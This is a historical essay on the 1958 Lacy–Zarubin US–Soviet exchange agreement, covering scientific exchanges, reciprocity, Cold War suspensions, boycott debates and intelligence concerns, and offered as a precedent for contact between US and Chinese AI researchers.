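# The 1958 US–Soviet exchange agreement (Lacy–Zarubin) as a model for contact between US and Chinese AI scientists

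## What did the United States and the Soviet Union agree in 1958, and why?

On 27 January 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Washington on cultural, technical and educational exchanges. Historians usually call it the Lacy–Zarubin agreement, after William Lacy, the US Secretary of State's special assistant for East-West exchanges, and Georgi Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador, who signed it. It covered only 1958 and 1959, but the two governments kept renewing or replacing it until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Scientists, students, engineers, musicians and athletes travelled in both directions under these agreements.

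The 1958 agreement comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because the United States and China face a related choice about whether to let their scientists meet. Each country sees the other as its main rival in the technology and worries about what visitors might learn and take home, yet some researchers in both want to meet, either to do science or to discuss the dangers. People who favour contact point out that Washington and Moscow agreed to exchanges while preparing for nuclear war with each other. How well that precedent supports their case depends partly on what the two governments expected to gain.

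### The Geneva proposal and the new American policy

The United States proposed an exchange programme to the Soviet Union during the Second World War and again in October 1945, but Moscow turned it down both times. In July 1955, the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union met in Geneva. They spent most of their time on disarmament and Germany, but President Eisenhower also raised travel and information. In a broadcast after his return, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit, he said there had been "the greatest possible degree of agreement" on visits between the countries.

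That agreement broke down over the details. The leaders had told their foreign ministers to continue the discussion, and in Geneva that autumn the three Western powers presented a 17-point proposal for reducing barriers in information media, culture, education, publishing, science, sport and tourism. The Soviets rejected it, complaining that it favoured the exchanges Washington valued over the ones Moscow wanted. They also disliked the multilateral approach. According to the National Research Council's *Scientists, Engineers, and Track-Two Diplomacy* (2004), a history of cooperation between the two countries' academies of sciences, the Soviets suggested turning some of the points into bilateral programmes instead. The 1958 agreement grew out of that suggestion.

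Washington was slow to take it up. American policy since March 1955 had allowed limited exchanges, but in practice officials waited for proposals from the Soviets or from private Americans and then decided whether to approve them. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles thought the exchanges had bogged down, and in May 1956 he drafted a new policy himself. In the resulting State Department paper, *East-West Exchanges*, he argued that the United States could not use force against the Soviet bloc but could encourage its people to want more freedom and a better standard of living. The paper has five objectives, none of which concerns the progress of science or the danger of nuclear war: to give Soviet citizens a factual picture of the outside world, to show Soviet intellectuals how much freedom their American counterparts had, to stimulate demand for personal security, to stimulate demand for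 consumer goods, and to encourage nationalism in Moscow's Eastern European satellites.

Dulles defended the paper before the National Security Council, the president's senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, on 28 June 1956. The minutes, published as the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 289th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), are the fullest record of what American officials expected from exchanges. Dulles told the Council that Moscow wanted useful technical information and a precedent for exchanges with other countries. Once the Americans had accepted Soviet visitors, he said, weaker countries would find it hard to refuse them, and the Soviets could make political gains there that were out of reach in the United States.

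Dulles hoped that accurate knowledge of life in the United States would lead Soviet citizens to press their government for similar rights and comforts, leaving it less energy and money for what he called its attack on the free world. He did not expect every visit to benefit the United States, which might accept a loss on one exchange to gain a net advantage across the programme.

His colleagues were uneasy, and several of their objections resemble those made today about Chinese researchers. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the Soviet government would hand-pick and control its delegations, while any American could go to the Soviet Union but would see only what the hosts chose to show. He also feared that such contacts would strain US alliances, because friendly governments would struggle to explain to their voters why contacts that were safe for Americans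 were dangerous for them. Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks argued that because the law forbade selling radio tubes to the Soviet Union, letting Soviet visitors look at them in an American plant violated the spirit of export controls. He wanted the United States to get something in return for every Soviet team.

The Attorney General thought it obvious that Moscow used delegations for espionage, and complained that many of the monitors private organisations had supplied to accompany visitors had failed at the job. J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, listed cases of spying by Soviet visitors from the previous six months, but said he agreed with the foreign policy aims. Nobody at the meeting proposed rejecting the policy outright. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey defended it most bluntly, saying that the country had to decide whether to go to war with the Soviet Union or live with it,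 and had so far tried to do a little of both.

Vice President Nixon reminded the Council that Eisenhower had already made clear he favoured taking the risk, and the Council adopted the paper with minor changes. Eisenhower approved it the next day as NSC 5607. The State Department ran the programme in consultation with the Justice Department, told the Departments of Defense and Commerce about proposed exchanges in advance, and judged each proposal on its merits. Dulles had successfully opposed a larger supervising board, arguing that it would guarantee that nothing happened.

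### Hungary and the negotiation

The programme stopped within months, when the administration suspended government exchanges with the Soviet Union after Soviet troops crushed the uprising in Hungary in November 1956. Dulles supported the suspension but hesitated to announce it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records his worry, at a staff meeting on 3 December, that an announcement would imply that the earlier exchanges had been "taken in [the] Soviet interest". Any government that treats contact as serving its own interests faces a similar difficulty if it then withdraws that contact as a punishment. The department's spokesman told reporters the same day that a reappraisal was under way. It did not extend to the rest of Eastern Europe, and the spokesman knew of no attempt to discourage private exchanges.

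After a short break, the exchange programme revived to some extent in the summer of 1957, according to a memorandum by Lacy that Carey (1958) forwarded to the head of the CIA in *East-West Exchange Program*. Lacy wrote that Soviet willingness to formalise exchanges led to negotiations. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had begun to call for an agreement that summer. Lacy and Zarubin opened their talks on 28 October 1957, just over three weeks after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

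The Soviet side arrived with a long list of economic, scientific and technical proposals. The intelligence committee that advised the State Department on proposed visits outlined the list in the CIA's *Third Semi-Annual Report of IAC Ad Hoc Committee on Exchanges* (1958). Before the talks, the Soviets had asked for stays of three to six months in 14 fields, when the usual tour lasted a few weeks. The committee responded with four more fields that the Americans would like to see. Guy Coriden, an intelligence officer on the programme, writes in *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits* that the Soviets quietly dropped the idea of long stays when they met such counterproposals.

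On students, it was the Americans who asked for more. Ten days before the signing, Dulles reported in a *Memorandum From Secretary of State Dulles to President Eisenhower* that the Soviets had first offered to exchange five students, and that the Americans had talked them up to 20 for the first year and 40 for the second. He understood that the Americans had also won the right to decide where in the country to place Soviet students. Moscow had wanted to keep the students in groups, which Dulles believed was so that they would watch each other. Eisenhower had suggested a much bigger exchange that day "in the interest of accelerating the awakening of Russia". Dulles advised against pressing for a number he was certain the Soviets would refuse, but thought the bigger exchange might work as a second step.

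American universities had wanted such an exchange for years. Byrnes (1976) writes in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that the impulse for the agreement came from American specialists on Russia who wanted their students to be able to work there. They were less happy with the agreement their government negotiated. According to Byrnes, the committee the universities had set up to manage the exchange learned too late that it would have to deal with the Soviet ministry of higher education. The ministry controlled the universities but had no influence over the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whose institutes did most of the country's academic research.

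### What Moscow wanted

Dulles was describing an opponent's motives, but Soviet conduct in the talks supports the first half of his account. The long technical list, the requests for months-long stays and the reluctance over students are all consistent with a government that wanted expertise and was wary of the rest of the exchange. The National Research Council reports that in later years the Soviets still gave priority to technology and the Americans to culture and information, and that the Americans often withheld approval of technical visits until Moscow gave way on cultural ones.

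The theory about precedents looks weaker, because Moscow had begun signing cultural agreements with Western countries, including Norway and Belgium, before it had one with the United States. It did not need an American example to reach those agreements. But Dulles was thinking mainly of poorer states in Latin America, Asia and Africa, and his department took the risk seriously to the end. Two days after the signing, the department sent a confidential policy statement to 99 diplomatic and consular posts, according to the document list in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960*.

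Dulles said less to the Council about two other Soviet motives. First, Khrushchev believed that a formal agreement with the United States would help confirm the Soviet Union as a power of equal rank, and visits abroad by Soviet dancers and scientists would show off its achievements. Second, Soviet scientists, scholars and artists had been asking for foreign contacts since Stalin's death in 1953, and the agreement let the government meet some of that demand while controlling who travelled.

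### What the agreement contained

According to Coriden, the agreement touched on every technical, educational, cultural, athletic, scientific and governmental field. It was much more definite about some fields than others.

Broadcasting was among the more prominent items. Time magazine reported that the two countries would exchange radio and television programmes on science, industry, agriculture, education, public health and sport, along with some carefully censored programmes on international politics. They would also exchange recordings of folk, classical and contemporary music. Other provisions covered films, performing artists, athletes, tourism and exhibitions.

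The Soviets got little of what they had asked for in industry. The agreement provided for three delegations of industrialists, which according to the CIA report covered steel, iron ore and plastics. Agriculture and medicine did better, with a number of specific projects, and the health provisions also covered individual lecturers, medical journals and medical films. Coriden calls the agreement a working base to which either side could suggest additions, and the Soviets soon did so. In a note included in the CIA's *A Partial Listing of Exchange Programs*, they asked for a further exchange in 1958 of specialists in pipe-rolling mills, beyond the technical delegations already in the agreement.

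The key provisions for scientists were in Section IX. The Soviets had proposed an exchange between their Academy of Sciences and the US National Academy of Sciences. In January 1958 the two governments accepted this in principle but left the academies to work out the programme. The academies reached an agreement in July 1959, which cites the first three paragraphs of Section IX as part of its authority.

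Reinhardt and Nemudrov (2023), in *Lacy—Zarubin Agreement of 1958*, regard the agreement as extremely specific and credit the two negotiating teams for this. They argue that the officials understood each other more easily because they were pragmatic professionals with similar careers, and that the agreement's precision helped it survive later crises. Their argument is plausible for the student exchanges and industrial delegations, where the negotiators settled numbers or subjects, but it fits the scientific exchanges less well and hardly applies to the films.

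### An executive agreement, and the rule of reciprocity

Lacy and Zarubin signed an executive agreement, which a president can make on his own authority, rather than a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. It took effect the day they signed it, according to the Monthly Catalog's entry for *Cultural, technical, and educational exchanges*. The State Department printed the text in its Bulletin (volume 38, page 243) and in its treaty series as number 3975. Most of what the Americans promised, such as admitting visitors and arranging their tours, was already within the executive's power. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, called the agreement a possible "beginning of a beginning". Eisenhower's *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union* (1958) mentioned only better understanding between the two peoples, but the paper his National Security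 Council had adopted in 1956 described exchanges as part of a policy "designed to weaken International Communism".

Moscow needed a formal agreement more than Washington did. Every Soviet body that took part belonged to the state, and a ministry could not plan or budget for visits without authority from above. A signed agreement provided that authority and protected officials, who could cite it if anyone later asked why they had dealt with Americans.

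On the American side, private bodies such as universities, companies, scientific societies, film studios and concert promoters did most of the work and paid many of the bills. This kept the programme cheap for the government and gave it wide support, but American negotiators could not fully deliver what they promised. Coriden complained that the negotiators had no public money to guarantee that an agreed visit would take place. He also described private citizens who read about the new policy in the newspapers and made elaborate plans to entertain Soviet guests, unaware that officials might be bargaining over the same subject. The Soviet government, by contrast, could issue a single invitation in each field and stick to it.

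The American answer was reciprocity, the rule that each visit or privilege granted to one side must be matched by a comparable one for the other. This made Weeks's quid pro quo a general policy. American officials insisted on it because they thought a Soviet engineer could learn a great deal about American industry from published journals, while Americans had few ways to learn about Soviet industry except by going there. If Soviet visitors wanted to see a particular plant, the State Department could ask in return to see a Soviet plant that no American had visited. Coriden thought that this had gained Americans some limited access, and that Soviet refusals were informative too, since they showed which places Moscow was sensitive about.

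It was hard to decide what counted as comparable, and for films it took months. The agreement referred to "equality" and "mutually acceptable financial terms". When negotiators met in March 1958, the Soviets took equality to mean that each country would buy the same number of films. The Americans replied that Hollywood made about 400 features a year and the Soviet studios fewer than a quarter as many. The talks failed, resumed in Moscow in September, and led to a deal in October only after the head of the American delegation went to see Khrushchev. Byrnes reports that in 1959 the Soviet Union bought ten American features, and American distributors bought seven Soviet ones and lost almost $500,000 on them.

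## How did the exchange of scientists work, and how did it survive?

Reciprocity was easier to arrange for scientists than for films, because negotiators could count the people exchanged and the months they stayed. At first, most scientists travelled through one of two programmes. The US National Academy of Sciences and the Soviet Academy of Sciences exchanged established researchers, while American universities and the Soviet ministry of higher education mainly exchanged graduate students and young lecturers. In the 1970s, the two governments added much larger agreements for joint research.

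### The agreement between the academies

In April 1958, the president of the Soviet academy, Alexander Nesmeyanov, gave a draft agreement to his American counterpart, Detlev Bronk. Bronk took 15 months to sign an agreement. According to Byrnes, he and his colleagues disliked the idea because they thought scientists should be able to travel without any organisation arranging it. The two academies were also an odd match, since the American one was an honorary and advisory society with no research institutes of its own.

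The agreement of 9 July 1959, which the National Research Council reprints, ran for two years. About 20 prominent scientists from each side, at least half of them academy members, would lecture, hold seminars and look at current research. Other scientists would spend a month studying work in a named field, and a few would stay for up to a year to do research.

For visits of one month or longer, the sending academy chose the scientist. At least three months ahead, it had to tell the host academy what the scientist wanted to study, the dates of the visit, and which institutions he or she hoped to see. Once the host had accepted, the sending academy gave at least ten days' notice of departure. It paid the scientist's salary and international travel. The host provided free lodging, medical care, and access to laboratories and libraries, and paid for necessary travel inside the country and materials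 the work required.

The appendices list 18 one-month visits by Soviet scientists and 17 by Americans, plus six longer stays each way that total 32 person-months per side. The subjects match less closely, with six of the 14 fields on each one-month list appearing on both: radioastronomy, solid-state physics, microbiology, the biochemistry of cancer, organ transplantation and influenza. About half of the other fields on the Soviet list had obvious engineering uses, including automatic control, gas dynamics and the latest American spectroscopic equipment. The Soviets also wanted a six-month stay in information theory and five months on metallurgy.

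The Americans asked mostly to study basic science, such as probability, cosmic rays, the physiology of the nervous system and lakes. One of their longer stays was for research on conditioned reflexes, especially in primates. Another was for work on non-linear systems, a subject close to automatic control, so the contrast with the Soviet requests was not complete.

Byrnes traces the difference to the way each academy picked people. The Soviet academy identified fields in which the country was weak and sent selected scholars to improve them, whereas the American academy tried to help any competent scientist who wanted to go. Philip Handler, a later president of the American academy, described the same imbalance at a congressional hearing in January 1980 (U.S. Congress, *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange*, 1980). He said that American visitors and hosts were all volunteers,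 while Soviet scientists needed official approval to travel and had to receive whichever guests the authorities designated. Soviet officials could therefore guarantee that their scientists would take part, but Handler could not make Americans do so.

Either side could also keep a subject off the list. *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* (Doel 2025) describes a 1959 American proposal for research on cold climates, which would have taken visitors near Soviet missile and radar sites. A geologist involved in the programme wrote to Bronk that "the Soviets froze up like permafrost." The academies never approved the topic. From 1964, at American insistence, their agreements stopped specifying fields in advance.

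### The university exchanges

The Inter-University Committee on Travel Grants, which American universities had founded in 1956, ran the other programme until 1968, when the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX) took over. Participants usually spent a semester or an academic year abroad. Each side nominated its own candidates, and the host side decided whether it could place them.

Here too, the two countries sent equal numbers of people, but in different fields. Most of the Americans studied Russian history, literature or politics, while the great majority of the Soviets were scientists and engineers. Moscow therefore had two routes for sending scientists to the United States, while American scientists mainly used one of them.

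The universities also tried to deal with each other directly. The second general agreement, signed in November 1959, paired Columbia with Moscow, Harvard with Leningrad, Yale with Kiev and Indiana with Tashkent. Byrnes, who was involved in the exchanges, says that these links "failed utterly". The Tashkent delegation spent its dollars on a taxi to Bloomington, Illinois, before reaching Bloomington, Indiana, unannounced, when every hotel was full. The ministry's control over Soviet universities was a more serious problem. Letters from Harvard's president to the head of Leningrad University went first to the ministry, which did not always pass them on. The universities abandoned the arrangement in 1962.

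### How many people went

The two governments planned far more than they carried out. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, written in February 1961, reported that only about 40 percent of the exchanges planned for 1960 had taken place. Rusk attributed the uneven results mainly to the Soviet preference for scientific and technical visits over long stays and exchanges of information. The 40 percent figure covers every kind of exchange, so the share of planned scientific visits that took place was probably higher. According to the State Department, the two sides had never carried out the radio and television provisions of the 1958 agreement.

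The university programme was small but lasted a long time. Tsypkin (1986) counts 1,742 Americans and 1,770 Soviets between 1958 and 1983, or about 70 people a year in each direction. The figures come from *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, a critical paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The total is for IREX but starts ten years before IREX existed, so it must include the committee's participants.

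The academies exchanged fewer people. According to Handler, their programme sent about 30 people a year each way, for a total of 100 months. Doel writes that visits grew from 20 a year to hundreds, but that count seems to include much more than the formal programme, since Doel's example is an oceanography congress in Moscow that about 200 American scientists attended.

### Growth, decline and détente

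The two governments renegotiated the general agreement about every two years, and the talks went faster when relations were good. The first agreement took three months to negotiate, but the second took two weeks and expanded nearly every programme. The third, in March 1962, added about 15 percent. More Americans travelled in 1964 and 1965 than in any other years between 1960 and 1972.

Americans were less keen on exchanging scientists than on exchanging students. In a Harris poll published in December 1963, 69 percent approved of exchanges of young scholars, but only 34 percent favoured exchanges of scientists and engineers, and 54 percent opposed them.

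The agreements of 1964, 1966 and 1968 each reduced the academic programmes. Byrnes blames the fall of Khrushchev, the war in Vietnam, crises in the Middle East and Soviet worries about dissent. Khrushchev's fall cannot explain the 1964 reduction, because the two sides signed that agreement eight months before he lost power. By 1967, academic exchanges were 30 percent below their average for the previous nine years. The Soviet proposals for the next agreement arrived almost eight months late, after the period they were meant to cover had begun.

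The agreement of February 1970 took a week to negotiate and reversed the decline, although the number of travellers did not recover until 1973. Byrnes found that changes in the numbers usually followed political events by about two years. He also thought that Moscow now badly needed Western science and technology, which would explain the form of the next expansion.

Between 1972 and 1974, the two governments signed 11 specialised agreements on subjects such as health, the environment, space, energy, agriculture and transport. (Tsypkin counts 12, apparently because he includes the general agreement.) According to the National Research Council, Henry Kissinger made the agreements a centrepiece of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow. Government agencies ran the programmes. Scientists from both countries agreed on a joint plan, did their share of the work in their own laboratories,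 and met periodically to compare results. Under the environmental agreement, for example, they compared Lake Erie with Lake Baikal and sailed on joint research cruises in the Pacific.

The new agreements soon grew much larger than the older programmes. By the late 1970s, Tsypkin reports, they brought nearly 1,000 Soviet visitors a year to the United States. He also describes a government review under President Carter, which found that officials had approved many projects because they helped détente rather than for their scientific value. Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, gave a more favourable account at a congressional hearing. He said that Soviet methods of treating waste water would have cost the United States $55 million to develop, and that Soviet fusion research had saved it up to two years of experiments. Press was defending a programme he helped oversee, but he also described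 its failures. When the Soviets would not share their technology for moving ships through ice, the United States ended cooperation on that subject and renewed the transport agreement for two years instead of five.

### Afghanistan, Sakharov and Poland

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following month, the Soviet government exiled Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and human rights campaigner, to the closed city of Gorky. Sakharov was a foreign associate of the American academy, so his exile affected scientists more directly than the invasion did.

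The Carter administration cut activities but left the specialised research agreements in force. On 7 January 1980, it postponed three high-level meetings and cancelled the shipment to Moscow of American equipment for a joint experiment in generating electricity. From then on, the State Department reviewed every event planned under the 11 agreements and allowed only those with a specific scientific or humanitarian benefit. It turned away a Soviet delegation on science policy because a deputy minister was leading it, but let in specialists on fire-resistant buildings. Six American cancer researchers were still due to go to the Soviet Union. Thomas Pickering, an assistant secretary of state, told the hearing that the government was maintaining a low level of activity so that the arrangements would still work when relations improved.

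The American academy made a similar distinction. In February, its council voted 10 to 3 to suspend joint symposia, workshops and new initiatives with the Soviet academy for six months, according to Nature's *Hamburg forum a success* (1980). It left individual visits to each scientist's conscience. The first event cancelled was a laser conference in Arizona, which 20 Americans and 15 Soviets had planned to attend. The council later extended the suspension, which lasted until 1985.

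It also exempted talks on arms control. In September 1979, before the invasion, Handler and the president of the Soviet academy had tentatively agreed to start these talks. Soviet documents in the Bukovsky Archive's *US and Soviet Academies of Science* (2016) show how closely the Communist Party supervised the Soviet academy. In December 1980, the party's Central Committee approved preliminary talks but told the academy to submit its delegation's membership and instructions for approval. The academy had reported that an American official saw the talks as one way to restore the meetings the Americans had broken off. Specialists from the two academies met in June 1981 and began regular closed meetings in January 1982. This was a track-two dialogue, meaning policy talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments.

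Historians disagree about whether all this amounted to an interruption. The National Research Council says that the academies' programme continued "uninterrupted", while Tsypkin says that the general agreement expired and that the American academy cancelled its programme. Tsypkin is right about the general agreement but wrong about the academy, which suspended joint meetings and not individual visits. "Uninterrupted" is too strong as well, since those meetings stopped for five years. Taken together, the sources give this picture of the years from 1980 to 1985:

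| Programme | What happened |
|---|---|
| General agreement | Lapsed after 1979; a new one followed in November 1985 |
| Joint meetings of the academies | Stopped from February 1980 until 1985, except on arms control |
| Individual visits between the academies | Continued, but shrank |
| University exchanges under IREX | Continued on a smaller scale |
| Agreements on science and technology, space, and energy | Lapsed after Poland imposed martial law in December 1981 |
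| Agreements on health, the environment, agriculture, oceans, atomic energy, artificial hearts and housing | Survived; both sides had renewed them by the end of 1985 |

The academies could continue without a general agreement because they had their own, which they had renewed every two years. The National Research Council reports that their individual visits fell from 167 person-months a year each way in the mid-1970s to 50 in the early 1980s. It blames budget cuts at the National Science Foundation, which paid for the American side. Politics does not fully explain the fall, since Handler's figure of 100 in January 1980 suggests that much of it came before the crisis.

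### The argument over a boycott

American scientists were arguing about whether to boycott Soviet institutions well before Sakharov's exile. In 1977, the Association for Computing Machinery, the largest American society for computer scientists, resolved not to cooperate with or co-sponsor any meeting in the Soviet Union. About 2,500 American scientists later signed declarations supporting two imprisoned colleagues, the physicist Yuri Orlov and the computer scientist Anatoly Shcharansky, and many of them proposed to end all cooperation until Moscow freed the two men.

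The dispute was sharpest over a forum in Hamburg in February 1980, where scientists from 35 countries were to meet under the Helsinki Accords of 1975. The Soviet Union had made human rights commitments in those accords. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist who had emigrated to New York, wanted Americans to stay away. He pointed out that Moscow had imprisoned more than 20 people for monitoring whether it kept its commitments, and had faced no serious consequences. He argued that eminent scientists who attended would lend their reputations to an arrangement that let Moscow do this, and that any protest they made would produce a mild resolution at best. He was sure that earlier refusals to cooperate had saved some people from arrest.

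Anthony Ralston, a former president of the computing society, told the hearing that genuine cooperation was impossible when the Soviet government chose participants for political reasons and jailed others in the same field. He thought the American lead in computing gave his colleagues unusual leverage. Sakharov had praised the society's resolution, saying it had "hit exactly the right nail". But Ralston admitted it was almost impossible to measure what such protests achieved.

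Handler replied that a boycott would spare Soviet delegates from having to answer for their government in front of 33 other countries. But he did not want business as usual. When a scientist due to visit the Soviet Union asked what he would do in his place, Handler said he would not go. He thought, though, that refusals would carry more weight if individuals chose them than if Washington ordered them. John Edsall, a Harvard biochemist, added that Soviet scientists wanted contact and that their government was obstructing it. He said Americans would have to return to dialogue eventually, and that this would be easier if they had never entirely stopped.

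Much of the disagreement was about how highly the Soviet government valued these contacts. Press thought scientists could not influence the leadership's decisions on matters such as Afghanistan or Sakharov. But he believed American pressure had persuaded Moscow to send younger, active researchers, including Jewish scientists, and fewer officials. If he was right, scientists had some power over the terms of the exchange, but they could use it only while the exchange continued and Moscow believed they might withdraw.

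The Americans went to Hamburg. After two weeks, the delegates agreed on a statement that called respect for human rights one of the foundations of better cooperation but did not mention Sakharov. Nature considered the statement more than diplomatic politeness, but it was also close to what Turchin had predicted.

Individual scientists decided for themselves whether to take part. Doel describes a group of climate researchers who had accepted an invitation to a symposium in Siberia in 1980 and then disagreed about whether to go. One wanted to make "a small personal protest", while another feared sinking back into a cold war. Four of them went. David Apirion, a microbiologist, visited the Soviet Union that year, spent a night in jail after meeting people the authorities had not allowed to emigrate, and never took part again.

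### The revival

The American academy ended its suspension in 1985, while Sakharov was still in Gorky. According to the National Research Council, the academy's council had concluded that contact with the Soviet academy had declined so much that it had no realistic hope of getting help with human rights cases. The suspension had expressed the American scientists' anger, but it had not freed Sakharov, and it had weakened a channel they might have used to help him.

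In November 1985, the two governments announced a new general agreement at the Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. Officials could build on several research agreements that were still in force, and IREX and the academies had never stopped sending people. Relations between the academies warmed over the next few years. Mervis, in *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets*, reports that they eventually replaced a two-year agreement with a nearly identical one lasting five years. Some American participants remember the 1980s as the best period of the exchanges. Doel attributes this partly to political change in Moscow and partly to the two decades that scientists on both sides had spent building trust and learning to work around official restrictions.

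## Were the exchanges a channel for espionage or a bridge?

Some of the scientists who built this trust also supplied information to their governments. Both countries used the exchanges for intelligence from the beginning, although historians know more about the American effort because the CIA has released many of its records.

### How the United States used the visits

The CIA took an interest in exchanges before the programme formally existed. After a Soviet farming delegation toured Iowa in 1955, the White House asked the agency for all the intelligence it had obtained from the visitors. The Soviets also invited several American scientists who happened to be CIA sources. These scientists feared that a trip to Moscow would harm their reputations at home, so the head of the CIA's Contact Division, which dealt with them, asked for a government statement approving such visits. According to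 the CIA's *Informal History*, an internal account from about 1974, Eisenhower's approval of exchanges in 1956 came with three security measures: intelligence agencies would advise the State Department on proposed visits, they would collect information from Americans who took part, and the FBI would handle counter-intelligence.

The advice came from the exchanges committee, which the intelligence agencies had set up that February. The CIA supplied its chairman and staff, and the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission also had seats. The Commerce Department joined in 1959 because it enforced export controls on technical data. In 1963, President Kennedy decided there were too many intelligence committees, so officials abolished this one and gave its members and duties to a new body, which was called COMEX by the 1980s.

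For each proposed visit, the committee compared what American intelligence would gain with what the Soviets would gain in intelligence and technology. It also suggested visits for Americans to request. From 1963, its military members also gave an opinion on whether a visitor's itinerary would bring him into contact with work the Defense Department funded. The State Department made the final decision and could overrule the committee for policy or propaganda reasons. Intelligence officers briefed some American travellers before they left and questioned them when they returned.

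Counter-intelligence was less orderly. In the May 1958 memorandum that Carey forwarded, Lacy complained that the Attorney General and the CIA had both refused responsibility for watching Soviet exchange visitors. The State Department therefore relied on the sponsors, tour directors and interpreters who accompanied official delegations. Lacy called them "merely an 'alarm system'" for alerting the Justice Department to suspicious behaviour. Soviet scientists who came on private invitations had no sponsors.

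Two weeks after Lacy and Zarubin signed the agreement, the committee assessed the 12 exchanges that had already taken place, nine with the Soviet Union and three with Poland. In its report, which the CIA has since released, it judged that they had given the United States a "moderate net advantage". But it thought the Americans had gained more from only four of the exchanges, while the Soviet bloc had gained more from five, including all three with Poland. It called the others even or reserved judgment.

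The overall verdict seems to rest on electronics, where the committee believed the Americans had learned most. They learned from contacts with Soviet engineers that the United States had been underestimating the Soviet industry, and got their first indication of the radio frequencies that Soviet satellites would use. The committee found Soviet gains harder to list. It knew of no case of visitors seeing classified work, though one delegate had pocketed part of an electronic tube. An American physicist reported that a Soviet professor had carried home as much information as "any ten US scientists" could absorb.

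Coriden was similarly confident about the visits planned under the 1958 agreement. He wrote that the schedule, with the additions the Americans had suggested, should give the United States "at least an even break from all viewpoints". He thought Soviet security officials were hindering their own side's efforts to acquire technology, since Moscow sometimes took six months to negotiate an itinerary. He also told of a Soviet scientist who was summoned to Moscow, arrived without a toothbrush, and learned that he was leaving the next morning for three weeks in the United States. But Coriden was assessing a programme he helped to run, and most of the visits had not yet happened.

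### The case that Moscow gained more

The joint research agreements of the 1970s made supervision harder because many of them had working groups with their own visits and meetings. The CIA's history criticizes officials for signing the agreements before discussing the security problems, unlike their predecessors in the 1950s. The Soviet State Committee for Science and Technology arranged such agreements to gain access to new technology at Western universities and companies, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). It asked the intelligence services to steal what it could not get openly.

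The fullest public account of this effort is the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which was probably the CIA's work. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, sent a copy with a covering letter, released as *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*. He wrote that the document did not identify its authors but that the recipient "may find the graphics and style familiar".

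According to the report, the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, drew up lists of the Western documents and equipment it wanted. In the early 1980s it issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors satisfied about a third of them. The main collectors were the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees helped to satisfy about 20 percent of the requests that were completely fulfilled, but they accounted for only about 5 percent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials considered most significant.

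Both percentages include what the three bodies collected anywhere in the world, much of it at conferences and through business contacts, so they don't measure what Moscow gained from the exchanges. They also probably leave out whatever KGB officers learned while posing as exchange scholars, because the KGB would have received the credit. The report also finds a rough correlation between the number of Soviet bloc scientists at leading American universities and the number of Soviet military requests naming those universities. But a strong engineering department would attract both, and the Department of Defense acknowledged that it had "little data" showing that specific scientists had orders to collect information.

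Tsypkin's paper for the Heritage Foundation, *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow*, describes individual cases. In 1976 and 1977, Sergei Gubin, from a Moscow institute known for training weapons scientists, visited the University of Michigan to study fuel-air explosions, in which a weapon releases a cloud of fuel and then detonates it. His host consulted for the US Navy on such weapons. According to Tsypkin, Gubin kept working on them after he returned home. Another visitor to Michigan, Kirill Rozhdestvenskiy, studied aircraft that fly just above the water, which interested the Soviet military. At Vanderbilt, the Estonian psychologist Talis Bachman studied how people and machines interact, and Tsypkin points out that such research is useful for designing cockpit displays.

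These cases show what the visitors studied, but not whether it contributed to Soviet weapons. Tsypkin alleges later weapons work only in Gubin's case, and he does not identify a weapon or anything in it that came from Michigan. His only cited source for the three cases is a letter in the journal Science by Frank Carlucci, an American official. Still, the committee had good reason to worry about a man with Gubin's background studying explosives with a Navy consultant, whatever he later did with the knowledge.

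Tsypkin also counted Soviet participants from ten institutes that trained military researchers. His figures add up to 36 people in a decade, or perhaps one in 20 of the Soviets who came through the university programme. He would reply that this understates the problem, because ordinary Soviet universities and academy institutes also did military research.

### Know-how and personal contact

Americans who defended the exchanges often argued that Soviet visitors could learn nothing they could not read in American journals. Tsypkin conceded some truth in this but thought it overlooked know-how, the practical knowledge of how to make something work. He relied on Arthur Alexander, a specialist on Soviet weapons at the RAND Corporation, who argued in *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (1982) that passing on know-how takes personal contact and often a dedicated effort by both people. Tsypkin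 added that a visitor working among American colleagues could find out which laboratories and people were worth watching, which would help Soviet intelligence choose its targets later.

Coriden had noticed something similar in the 1950s. Soviet visitors went home with Western methods that their country could already have learned from the Western publications it read so thoroughly. Apparently, Soviet engineers had to see the methods in use before they would adopt them. This observation supports Tsypkin's argument better than his own cases do, although Coriden was writing about industrial techniques in general and did not link them to weapons.

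### What the Corson panel found

In 1982, the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study of how much American technology was reaching the Soviet Union through open science. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel, which published its findings that year as the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security*. Intelligence agencies gave the panel secret briefings, and six members with higher clearances saw more.

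The panel found that the Soviets had acquired a great deal of American technology with military uses, but that "very little" of it had come through universities and open scientific communication. Admiral Bobby Inman, a senior intelligence official, estimated that Soviet and Eastern European intelligence services had obtained about 70 percent of this technology. Most of the rest came from legal purchases, publications and other Soviet organisations. The panel found no specific evidence that information from American universities had damaged national security.

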